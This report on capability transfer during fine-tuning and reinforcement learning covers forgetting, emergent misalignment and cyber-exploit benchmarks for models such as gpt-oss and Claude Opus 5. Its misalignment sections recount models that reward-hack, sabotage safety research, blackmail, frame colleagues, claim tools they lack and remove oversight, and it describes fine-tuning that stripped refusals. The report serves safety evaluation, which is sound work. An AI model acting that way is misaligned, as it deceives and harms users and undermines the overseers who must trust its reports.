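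Training a model to reason at greater length may be another way that training on one skill improves others. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of training on mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning on short solutions often lowered scores on other reasoning tasks. LIMO, a model fine-tuned on only 817 mathematics problems with long, self-checking solutions, improved by 10.2% on GPQA and 11.8% on a logic test, relative to its starting scores. Its answers in other fields also became much longer. So supervised fine-tuning does not always narrow a model's abilities, and a model that learns to reason at length can improve on any task where this helps, including tasks its developer would rather it stayed bad at.

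In a later study, *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025) broke reasoning into five skills: calculation, enumeration (listing all cases), simulation, fact retrieval and checking for errors. They tested the models that Huan and colleagues had released, along with smaller ones trained the same way. Reinforcement learning kept the five skills fairly even. On mathematics tests, the larger fine-tuned model scored below its base model on calculation, simulation and especially fact retrieval. Both methods transferred only weakly to non-reasoning tasks. The study shares models and an author with Huan and colleagues' study, so it adds detail more than independent confirmation.

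The best example of training that improves one capability without harming others or improving them much is in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes training Ling-3.0-Flash, a model with 124 billion parameters, to build interactive web applications. Reinforcement learning raised its pass rate on the main benchmark from 26.9% to 41.3%. Its scores on five other tests, covering code editing, instruction following, long documents, factual reliability and mathematics, rose by between 0.3 and 2.2 points. In log-odds, the gain on web applications was almost six times the gain on code editing and about 36 times the gain on mathematics.

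Supervised fine-tuning on web applications had presumably taught the model the basic format before reinforcement learning began. That may be one reason the gain spread so little. The reward also depended on how well each application met a detailed list of requirements, which is narrower than rewarding any chain of reasoning that reaches the right number.

Reinforcement learning can, however, weaken skills a model has already learned. In another set of runs, Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and science in sequence. Training on mathematics first gave 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science, while training on science first gave 77.8% and 25.4%. Science training alone had reached 38.3% in science, so the mathematics training that followed lowered the science score by about 13 points, to roughly the level of guessing. Some of that drop may again be due to format, since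 the science training used multiple-choice questions.

### Why reinforcement learning might spare other abilities

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that a model forgets less under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning because reinforcement learning changes it less. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, repeating each experiment with dozens of settings. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task but lowered the benchmark scores more.

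They measured movement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y|x) ln[π₀(y|x) / π(y|x)].

Here π₀(y|x) is the original model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, and π(y|x) is the trained model's. The researchers averaged this over prompts from the new task. In a toy experiment, where a small network learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even, a curve based on this average explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in the network's parameters explained only 34 to 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, a curve based on the same average explained 71%.

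Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to the original, as a simple example shows. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, equally correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. Keeping only the correct answers and rescaling gives A 75% and B 25%. Fine-tuning on a dataset in which every answer is B would instead push B to 100%. Both resulting models are always correct, but the first has a divergence of 0.9 from the original and the second 2.3, when the divergence weights answers by the trained model's probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the accurate model that is closest to the original by this measure.

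Further experiments support the idea that the source of the training text matters more than the training algorithm. In the toy task, supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Training only on the model's own correct answers, without penalising wrong ones, worked about as well as GRPO. A method that penalised wrong answers but used examples from other sources behaved like ordinary fine-tuning.

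Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning shifted the model less. On IFEval prompts, the divergence was 0.019, against 0.283 for fine-tuning on direct answers. Bai and colleagues found that all three methods altered about 98% of the parameters by similar amounts, so the difference is not in how much of the network changed. The difference isn't always visible in the model's internal activity either. On non-reasoning tasks, one measure of internal change was 36.9 for reinforcement learning and 38.2 for fine-tuning on reasoning traces, even though their IFEval scores were 70.0 and 42.3.

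Other explanations don't rest on divergence alone. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of the original model's circuits (groups of components that together perform a task) but learned the new task more slowly. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows mathematically, for a very simple classifier, that fine-tuning can disturb old predictions even when every example is correct, because it also fits the examples' style.

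*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, recommends divergence on the new task as a practical way to estimate forgetting. That looks optimistic, because although *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, the correlation between divergence and lost performance was only 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets.

In *RL Forgets!*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that handle both images and text on five recent reasoning tasks in succession, and found that standard reinforcement learning caused serious forgetting of the earlier tasks. They argue that forgetting depends on how much training changes the model's outputs on prompts from the old tasks. The change on the new task is a good proxy for this only when the tasks are similar. By the same reasoning, a small change on mathematics prompts would not guarantee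 that a model responds as before to requests for attack code.

These results may be compatible with the more favourable ones. Luo and colleagues, like Yang, Wang and colleagues, saw reinforcement learning erase skills that recent training had added. Abilities that models had earlier may be harder to erase. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further reinforcement learning on a family of reasoning models caused negligible loss on IFEval. But Shenfeld and colleagues say they do not know whether their result holds for the largest models.

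Small drift would explain at most why other abilities don't decline, but not why programming improves. Nor is it evidence that a dangerous ability is unchanged, since a divergence of just 0.084 accompanied a 27-point gain on MATH500.

### Factual recall and hazardous tasks

Reinforcement learning can improve recall when it rewards correct facts. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three models on short factual questions, told them not to reason in writing, and tested them on facts that were absent from the training questions. On Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 21.4% to 34.1% and Llama-3.1-8B from 30.2% to 46.4%. On SimpleQA, where the models started at around 4 or 5%, they did not improve meaningfully.

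The training seems to have made stored facts easier to reach, without adding new ones. Given 256 attempts, the untrained models could usually produce the facts that the trained models gave in one attempt. When the untrained model got a question wrong on its main attempt but right in 9 to 16 of 128 random attempts, the trained model answered correctly about 52% of the time. Even when the untrained model never gave the right answer in 128 attempts, the trained model did so 6 to 13% of the time. An evaluator who asks a model about exploits once, or even a hundred times, can therefore underestimate how much it has stored about them.

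The effect of mathematics training on recall is disputed. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, found that reasoning models produced or accepted more false statements than comparable ordinary models on three benchmarks. But four of their six pairs involved models fine-tuned on another model's reasoning traces, so the comparison is better evidence about supervised fine-tuning than about reinforcement learning. They also examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, had not. Most of R1's errors came from faulty reasoning steps, which a model can make without having lost any facts.

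*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that reasoning models other than DeepSeek-R1 seemed to do worse on SimpleQA than the models they were built from. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning were more reliable, although the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that Li and Ng report increases in hallucination even after that sequence. In a controlled experiment by Huan and colleagues, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised the HaluEval score from 35.7 to 40.7. These results give little reason to think that reasoning training adds much factual knowledge, and leave open whether it makes existing knowledge more or less reliable.

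Direct evidence on hazardous tasks is missing. None of the twelve benchmarks Huan and colleagues used measures the ability to cause harm, and neither do the tests in the studies by Bai, Jin and Yang, Wang and their colleagues. The closest substitute is the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, on which scores rose by 10.9 points after training that contained no programming problems. Reinforcement learning on mathematics probably adds little knowledge of software flaws, but it could still weaken the argument that a model is unable to cause harm by making the model better at using what it already knows.

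An evaluator could measure the effect of mathematics training on exploit writing without training another model, because Huan and colleagues have released theirs. The evaluator would give the trained models and the base model the same exploit-writing tasks, put equal effort into eliciting each model's best performance, and provide a few examples of the answer format. If a trained model still did better than the base model, mathematics training alone would have improved its ability to write exploits.

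## What else changes when a model is fine-tuned on one field?

Companies often adapt a finished model to one field, such as law or computer security, by supervised fine-tuning on examples from that field. The model may get worse at other things, though developers can limit this fairly well. It may also pick up tendencies that ability tests don't detect. These can undermine a propensity argument (that the model wouldn't cause harm) even when the inability argument (that it couldn't) looks unchanged.

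### Why other abilities decline

A language model has no separate compartment for each subject. The same parameters contribute to its answers about chemistry, law and Python, so an adjustment that helps with one can hurt another. For a single small training step, the change in the model's loss (its error) on some other task is roughly

ΔL_other ≈ −η ∇L_other · ∇L_new,

where η is the learning rate and each gradient ∇L is the direction in parameter space that raises that task's loss fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the new task also improves the other one. If they point in opposite directions, the other task gets worse, and the training data contain nothing to correct the damage. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting, and they have studied it since at least 1989, according to *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026).

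One remedy is to change fewer parameters. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each large matrix W of the original model and learns only a correction to it:

W_new = W + γAB.

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, A might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and B might have 16 rows and 4,096 columns. The number 16 is the rank, and γ is a scaling constant. Training then adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

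*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama-2-7B. It measured forgetting by the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. After fine-tuning on programming questions, the fully fine-tuned copy averaged 41.4% and a LoRA copy of rank 64 averaged 50.9%. But LoRA at that rank also learned less. It solved 41.7% of the programming problems after four passes through the data, while the best result for full fine-tuning was 49.7%. At rank 256, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on programming and still forgot less. In mathematics, full fine-tuning gave the better trade-off between learning and forgetting.

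Later work has qualified this result but not overturned it. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgets less even when both methods fit the new task equally well, though it can forget more at high learning rates. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025), plain LoRA still forgot a substantial amount, and penalizing changes that mattered to the old tasks recovered about 4 percentage points.

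To limit forgetting, developers often mix general data back into the training set. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* calls this the most widely adopted defence, and cites work in which it also helped the model learn the new task from less data. *RAFT* (2026) lists another family of methods, which penalise large changes to the model's parameters or outputs.

The settings of ordinary fine-tuning may matter as much as any of these. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to use software tools. Compared with the run that did best on tool use, a run with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points less on that task but retained 9.27 points more on a suite of earlier abilities. When Llama-3.1-8B was trained on a general knowledge test, supervised fine-tuning with suitable settings matched reinforcement learning with essentially no forgetting.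 This weakens Shenfeld and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning causes forgetting because its examples come from outside the model.

Lowering the learning rate does not always protect a model's other abilities. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports short runs on Qwen3-14B-Base, the same model that lost 27 points in instruction following when Huan and colleagues fine-tuned it only on mathematics. One pass through the training data at the higher learning rate lowered the instruction-following score from 64.2% to 54.3%, but one pass at a fifth of that rate lowered it to 40.5%, even though the model learned less mathematics.

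Joshi and colleagues choose their settings by adding the gain on the new task to the average change in earlier abilities. That suits a developer who wants a capable model, but it is a poor rule for assurance because it counts any improvement in an earlier ability as a benefit, even in skills that must stay weak for an inability argument to hold. Their suite also averages refusal of harmful requests and resistance to jailbreaks with seven other categories, so a better coding score could offset a drop in refusals.

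### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for biology and cybersecurity

Before releasing the parameters of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI deliberately trained the larger one to raise its hazardous abilities as far as it could. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with expert staff and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

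The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero and left general science scores intact. For biology, they then trained the model on specialist questions with a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it in a terminal on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and held back the professional-level ones for the final test. They compared the results with the original gpt-oss and with OpenAI's stronger closed model, o3. For biology, they also compared them with three open models from other companies (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with human experts.

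Biology scores rose substantially. On long written questions about creating biological threats, the original model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model exceeded the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still scored below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how but scored lower than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests.

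Cybersecurity performance hardly changed. The gain on professional challenges was within the margin of error. In simulated networks, where an attack takes many linked steps, every model scored 0% without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and choosing among several attempted actions added at most four points. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that neither version reached the company's "High" risk threshold, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

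Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to removing refusals and to browsing. Neither could help much in cybersecurity, because the original model had never refused the cyber tests, and in 74% of attempts the fine-tuned model didn't try to browse. It failed mostly because its general skills as an agent were poor: it misjudged time limits, misused tools, ignored hints and gave up on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively on such skills, so training on a few hundred security puzzles added little.

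Much of the difference between the two fields therefore comes from what limited the model in each. In biology, the limit was partly a safeguard, which an attacker with the parameters can remove. In cybersecurity, the model lacked the ability to carry out long tasks, which narrow training did not supply but a better general model might have. General improvement could therefore weaken an inability argument that rests on this limit, as well as the other two arguments.

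The experiment's main results cover each fine-tuned version only in its own field, so they don't show whether biology training changed cybersecurity skill or vice versa. OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets in pretraining. Even so, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a model with similar general scores and no such reduction.

### From insecure code to harmful attitudes

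In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. When they then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make money quickly, it sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) put the rate of such answers at 20%, rising to 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour in unrelated areas.

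Two controls make ordinary damage from fine-tuning an unlikely explanation for the result. One copy of the model learned from secure code written for the same requests. Another learned from the same insecure code, but the requests said the code was for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned on the standard questions. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, which seems to depend on what writing such code unasked implies about the assistant's character.

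Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced emergent misalignment in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also produced it by fine-tuning on wrong advice in eight other subjects, including health, car maintenance and mathematics. Correct advice in the same subjects had no such effect. Emergent misalignment also appeared when they rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers in reinforcement learning.

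Researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on text by morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They propose that a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and that making one of the nastier ones more prominent is an easy way to fit examples of bad code. The model would then imitate that character on other subjects too.

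*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this with a more direct test. Blocking a small set of such directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model that had never been fine-tuned raised it to as much as 45.4%.

How often the spread occurs depends heavily on the model and the data:

- **Model.** On Qwen2.5-32B, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found only 2.1% misaligned answers after insecure code in the usual chat format, against almost none after secure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, could partly predict which questions would draw bad answers from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning.
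- **Share of bad examples.** Wang and colleagues saw misalignment once a quarter of the health advice was wrong, but for code it took three quarters.
- **Range of subjects.** Spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more fields made the effect stronger in the persona-subspace experiments.
- **Origin of the examples.** Flawed code and answers written by people, as opposed to a model, produced less than 1% misalignment in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, once they set aside models that had become incoherent.

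The measurements are also fragile. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment with 120 examples of secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found a similarly quick recovery, but traced most of it to differences in answer length. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that much research on such behaviour relies on weak datasets and vague concepts, and that developers shouldn't base release decisions on it yet. The matched controls answer part of this criticism by showing that the content of the examples matters, but a rate of 20% on a handful of questions still isn't a good estimate of how often a model would misbehave in use.

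### When a model learns to cheat

Reward hacking is a more realistic example than insecure code, which no developer would train on deliberately. During reinforcement learning, a model may find a way to get the reward without doing the task, for instance by ending the program before the tests run.

Anthropic studied this in the late 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Researchers told a model about possible cheats, through synthetic documents or prompts, and then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's own production training in which those cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals.

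The most reliable remedy was inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats, but cheating no longer implies a badly behaved assistant. Dubiński and colleagues report that this cut the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%. Ordinary safety training on chat prompts removed misbehaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

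Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, replicated the main result on Llama-3.3-70B with 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so models had to cheat to pass. Models that learned to cheat became more willing to blackmail and to frame a colleague, unless they had cheated under an inoculation prompt. Copies trained in a patched environment, where cheating failed, did not become more willing either.

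They also tried to inoculate a model by first training it on 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as useful to developers. The model then spoke favorably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, higher than the 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on such documents. A model's stated views are evidently a poor guide to how later training will change it.

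Results on other models are weaker. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute got most of their models to cheat, but misalignment did not consistently spread to other behavior. One small model, Olmo-7B, framed a colleague in 65% of trials in its worst run, but its average over six tests was 12.8%. A copy trained without working cheats also became slightly more misaligned. The larger gpt-oss model hardly changed when it learned to cheat from prompts. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation prompting brought no measurable benefit in that study.

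Standard tests can also miss changes outside the trained field. Wang and colleagues examined an o3-mini model that had learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks. It scored 0% for misalignment on their main test, but it was more likely than a copy trained with strict grading to claim it had used tools it didn't have and to remove safety oversight.

### Abilities intact, dispositions changed

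The usual remedies for forgetting offer little protection against emergent misalignment. It appears even with a LoRA correction of rank 1, the smallest possible. Mixing in good data makes a model look safe on ordinary questions, but a cue can still trigger the bad behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat, and it gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25%.

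In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for seafood dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The trained model matched the original on a test of truthfulness and answered ordinary questions well. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip. Inoculation prompting had a similar weakness, since prompts resembling the one used in training could bring the behaviour back. The weakness was smaller when the model learned from its own outputs or from examples that included reasoning, which may be why the method worked better at Anthropic.

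The broadest comparison of abilities and dispositions comes from Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, using LoRA, and tested eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of training. For twelve of the datasets they also trained controls on good answers to the same prompts, and these showed almost no shift. If r is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and r′ the rate after, they define the shift as

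Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model now always behaves badly. A rise from 50% to 70%, for example, is a shift of 0.4. Capability in the table is the average of three tests, covering school science, mathematics and instruction following. All figures are averages over the 13 datasets.

| Model | Shift in bad behaviour | Change in capability (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
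| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −6.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −2.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −1.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | 0.0 |

Six of the models stayed within 1.7 points of their original capability scores, but the shifts in their behaviour ranged from almost zero to 0.306. The two Gemma-3 models shifted by nearly the same amount, though one lost 5.9 points of capability and the other gained 1.3. A developer could not have told from the capability scores alone which models had changed for the worse.

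Losses and gains could cancel out in these averages, and none of the three capability tests measures a hazardous skill. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run. Most models also gave more incoherent answers after fine-tuning, and the researchers excluded those answers when scoring behaviour. Qwen3.8-27B seemed unaffected, possibly because it has an unusual design in which LoRA reaches fewer of the components that combine information across the text. Still, the controls and the size of the differences make it hard to attribute the shifts to lost ability.

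Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on exploit code to help its customers find flaws in their own software. The training might make the model better at attacks, which would weaken the inability argument. If the examples look like the work of a careless or malicious programmer, the training might also change how the model behaves as an agent, which would weaken the propensity argument. Judging by the security-class control, stating a legitimate purpose in the training prompts should reduce that second effect but may not remove it. When Dubiński and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 the same kind of training and then put a teaching purpose in the test questions, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned.

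The company would therefore have to repeat its behavioural tests after fine-tuning, even if every capability score stayed the same, and include prompts that resemble the training data. It would also have to run these tests on the version it plans to release, because the helpful-only copy that evaluators use for inability arguments can have different dispositions. Wang and colleagues found that a helpful-only GPT-4o sometimes recommended suicide to users who had asked for help with an ordinary problem.

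## What happens when a developer leaves cyber tasks out of training?

When OpenAI trained gpt-oss on security challenges, its cyber skill hardly improved. In 2026 Anthropic did the reverse, releasing several Claude models that it had not deliberately trained on cyber tasks. If models learn to attack computers mainly by practising attacks, these models should have stayed weak at it as they improved at other things, and a developer could still have made an inability argument as general capability rose. The result was mixed. Opus 5, released in July, found software flaws about as often as Anthropic's strongest model but was clearly worse at exploiting them. Even so, it built about six times as many working Firefox exploits as the previous Opus model.

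### From Opus 4.7 to Opus 5

Anthropic's most capable models are called Mythos, followed by Opus and then Sonnet. In April 2026 the company gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, for defensive work, because the model was much better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting flaws.

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 later that month and announced that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. The announcement doesn't describe the method or the result. Scores on CyberGym don't show whether the efforts worked. In that test, a model tries to reproduce 1,507 known flaws in open-source software from a general description of each. Opus 4.7 scored 73.1% and Mythos Preview 83.1%, according to the system card for Opus 4.8 (the report on testing that accompanies a release). But Mythos Preview was the more capable model in general,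 so one would expect it to score higher even if the efforts had no effect.

Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from Opus 4.8, according to Quartz (2026). The model was only slightly more capable than Opus 4.7 overall, scoring 155.5 against 154.1 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its CyberGym score still rose to 78.8%, and its success rate in a test of exploiting Firefox rose from 1.2% to 8.8%. Perhaps the experiments had lowered Opus 4.7's scores and Opus 4.8 didn't undergo them, but that is a guess, and the two models did about equally well on a third test, OSS-Fuzz.

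Anthropic wrote that any cyber skill in Sonnet 5 probably came from general capability rather than targeted training. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 makes the same claim about that model and adds that Anthropic did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks.

Leaving cyber tasks out of training is a mild intervention. Opus 5 still learned from public web text, and Anthropic's description of the training data doesn't mention removing security material, so the model could have trained on a lot of text about exploits without being rewarded for writing one. It also improved a lot at programming and at long tasks, both of which an attacker needs.

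### Four tests of cyber skill

Anthropic compared Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, which it had released in June. It switched the safeguards off for these tests.

OSS-Fuzz is an internal test named after a Google project that feeds programs unusual inputs until they crash. The model gets an entry point into a fully patched program, with no hint about where a flaw might be. It must find a flaw and turn it into something an attacker could use. The test has about 830 entry points from 228 projects. A crash that corrupts memory scores 0.2, and taking over the program's flow of execution scores 1.0.

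The Firefox 147 test starts later in the process, with 50 categories of crash that an earlier Claude model had found. The model being tested works out which are useful and tries to build an exploit that copies a secret file. The exploit targets Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox and some of its other defences, so a success would not be enough to take over a real user's computer. Each model made 250 attempts, and gaining control of the processor's registers earned half marks.

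ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The model gets a vulnerable version and the patch that fixes it, which shows where the flaw is. A full success means being able to run any code the attacker chooses. Each model had 410 runs, and in half of them the test software prompted it to continue if it stopped early.

CyScenarioBench, by the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an entire attack, in several stages, against a simulated network with defensive monitoring and simulated employees. Anthropic used nine of its scenarios.

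The last column gives the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed, calculated from the scores.

| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OSS-Fuzz, targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| Firefox 147, register control or better | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
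| Firefox 147, full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, success rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

(In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic gives Opus 4.8 a success rate of 61.5% on OSS-Fuzz. This is almost certainly a slip, since the model's own card gives 61.5% as the share of targets on which it failed.)

### Evidence that exploiting flaws is partly separate

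Opus 5 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at exploiting them. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic describes this as a deliberate result of its training choices.

The two models were close in general capability, which makes the comparison more telling. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, cites index values of 162.1 for Opus 5 and 161 for Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. On Anthropic's tests of AI research skill, Opus 5 did better at speeding up a piece of low-level code (449 times faster, against 431) but worse at writing a compiler (80.9% of complex tests passed, against 85.3%). Opus 5 built 131 Firefox exploits, compared with about 220 expected if skill at exploits simply followed general capability.

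The model closed three quarters of the gap on ExploitBench but less than a third on OSS-Fuzz, although 4 and 13 successes are too few for a precise comparison.

### Evidence that general gains carry the skill along

The comparison with Opus 4.8 points the other way. Anthropic apparently didn't deliberately train either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 on cyber tasks, yet full Firefox exploits rose from 22 with Opus 4.8 to 131 with Opus 5. That increase of 109 closed more than half of the 199-exploit gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, the count rose from 2 to 99. These gains probably didn't come from practice at attacks.

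The choice of scale makes little difference here. Measured in log-odds, Opus 5 covered 56% of the distance on Firefox instead of 55%.

The two sets of results are compatible. In the earlier statistical model's terms, exploit writing seems to have a large general part. Leaving out cyber tasks may hold down the specific part, but the score still rises with general capability, and an inability argument depends on the score. It is hard to argue that a model can't help an attacker when it exploits a weakened Firefox in half its attempts, even if another model succeeds in nearly nine out of ten.

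Sonnet 5 shows how much general capability matters. Anthropic had given it no targeted cyber training either, and it succeeded in 3.3% of the CyScenarioBench attempts, against 24.4% for Opus 4.8, which seems to have been trained under the same policy. That difference is larger than the one between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

### Why the comparison is not an experiment

We can attribute the gap in exploits to the missing cyber training only if we know that Mythos 5 received such training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes their training only in general terms: public and private data, synthetic data, and fine-tuning towards the values the company wants. That description doesn't mention cyber tasks. If Mythos 5 wasn't trained on them either, something else made it better at exploits.

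Model size could also explain part of the gap. thezvi thinks the missing training contributes, but suspects that Mythos 5 is also a bigger model and that extra size helps more with the hardest and most dangerous tasks than with everyday ones. Results in biology give this some support. Opus 5 matched or slightly beat Mythos 5 on Anthropic's automated biology and chemistry tests, but Anthropic judged from further evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model there. This resembles the pattern in cyber, even though Anthropic's statement about leaving tasks out covers only cyber.

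The near tie in finding flaws may also have arisen because the test no longer separates strong models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a success rate of 78.7% on OSS-Fuzz. Mythos Preview had scored 76.7%. Four models were therefore within about three points of each other, although their full exploits ranged from 4 to 17. Models were still getting better at finding flaws outside this test. A Mozilla engineer says in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that version 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of version 5.1 in scans of Firefox. A harder test might have shown Opus 5 trailing Mythos 5 at finding flaws too. The gap in exploits would remain, but there would be less reason to think that training had separated exploiting flaws from finding them.

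The rise from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 may partly reflect Opus 5 having read about some of the Firefox flaws. Its training data runs to May 2026, a month after Anthropic first reported results on them. Irregular keeps its CyScenarioBench scenarios private to prevent such exposure, and Opus 5 gained only nine points over Opus 4.8 there. The smaller gain is consistent with exposure to the Firefox flaws, but it could also arise because CyScenarioBench tests a different kind of work.

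To settle the question, Anthropic would need a matched comparison of two copies of one model, with ordinary programming tasks as the control for cyber tasks. It trains models often enough that it could run a small comparison without much trouble. Until then, the Claude results are good evidence that a model's cyber skill can still rise when cyber tasks are left out of training, but weak evidence that leaving them out slows the rise.

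### Attacks on whole networks

The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks and, in findings that Anthropic reproduces, judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. In one simulated attack on a company's network, Opus 5 completed every step in 8 of 10 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, that difference is too small to be meaningful.

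A second network had basic defences such as antivirus software on every machine. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, although Mythos 5 completed more steps on average. Neither model finished an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of target in the water-utility example. Only Mythos Preview has done so, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the Institute draws no strong conclusion from the other models' failures.

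The Institute concluded that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly protected company networks once it has gained access. Leaving cyber tasks out of training therefore did not allow the developer to argue that the model is unable to cause that kind of harm. The simulations are easier than real attacks in some ways, because nobody responds to the alarms and the model starts inside the network and is given an objective.

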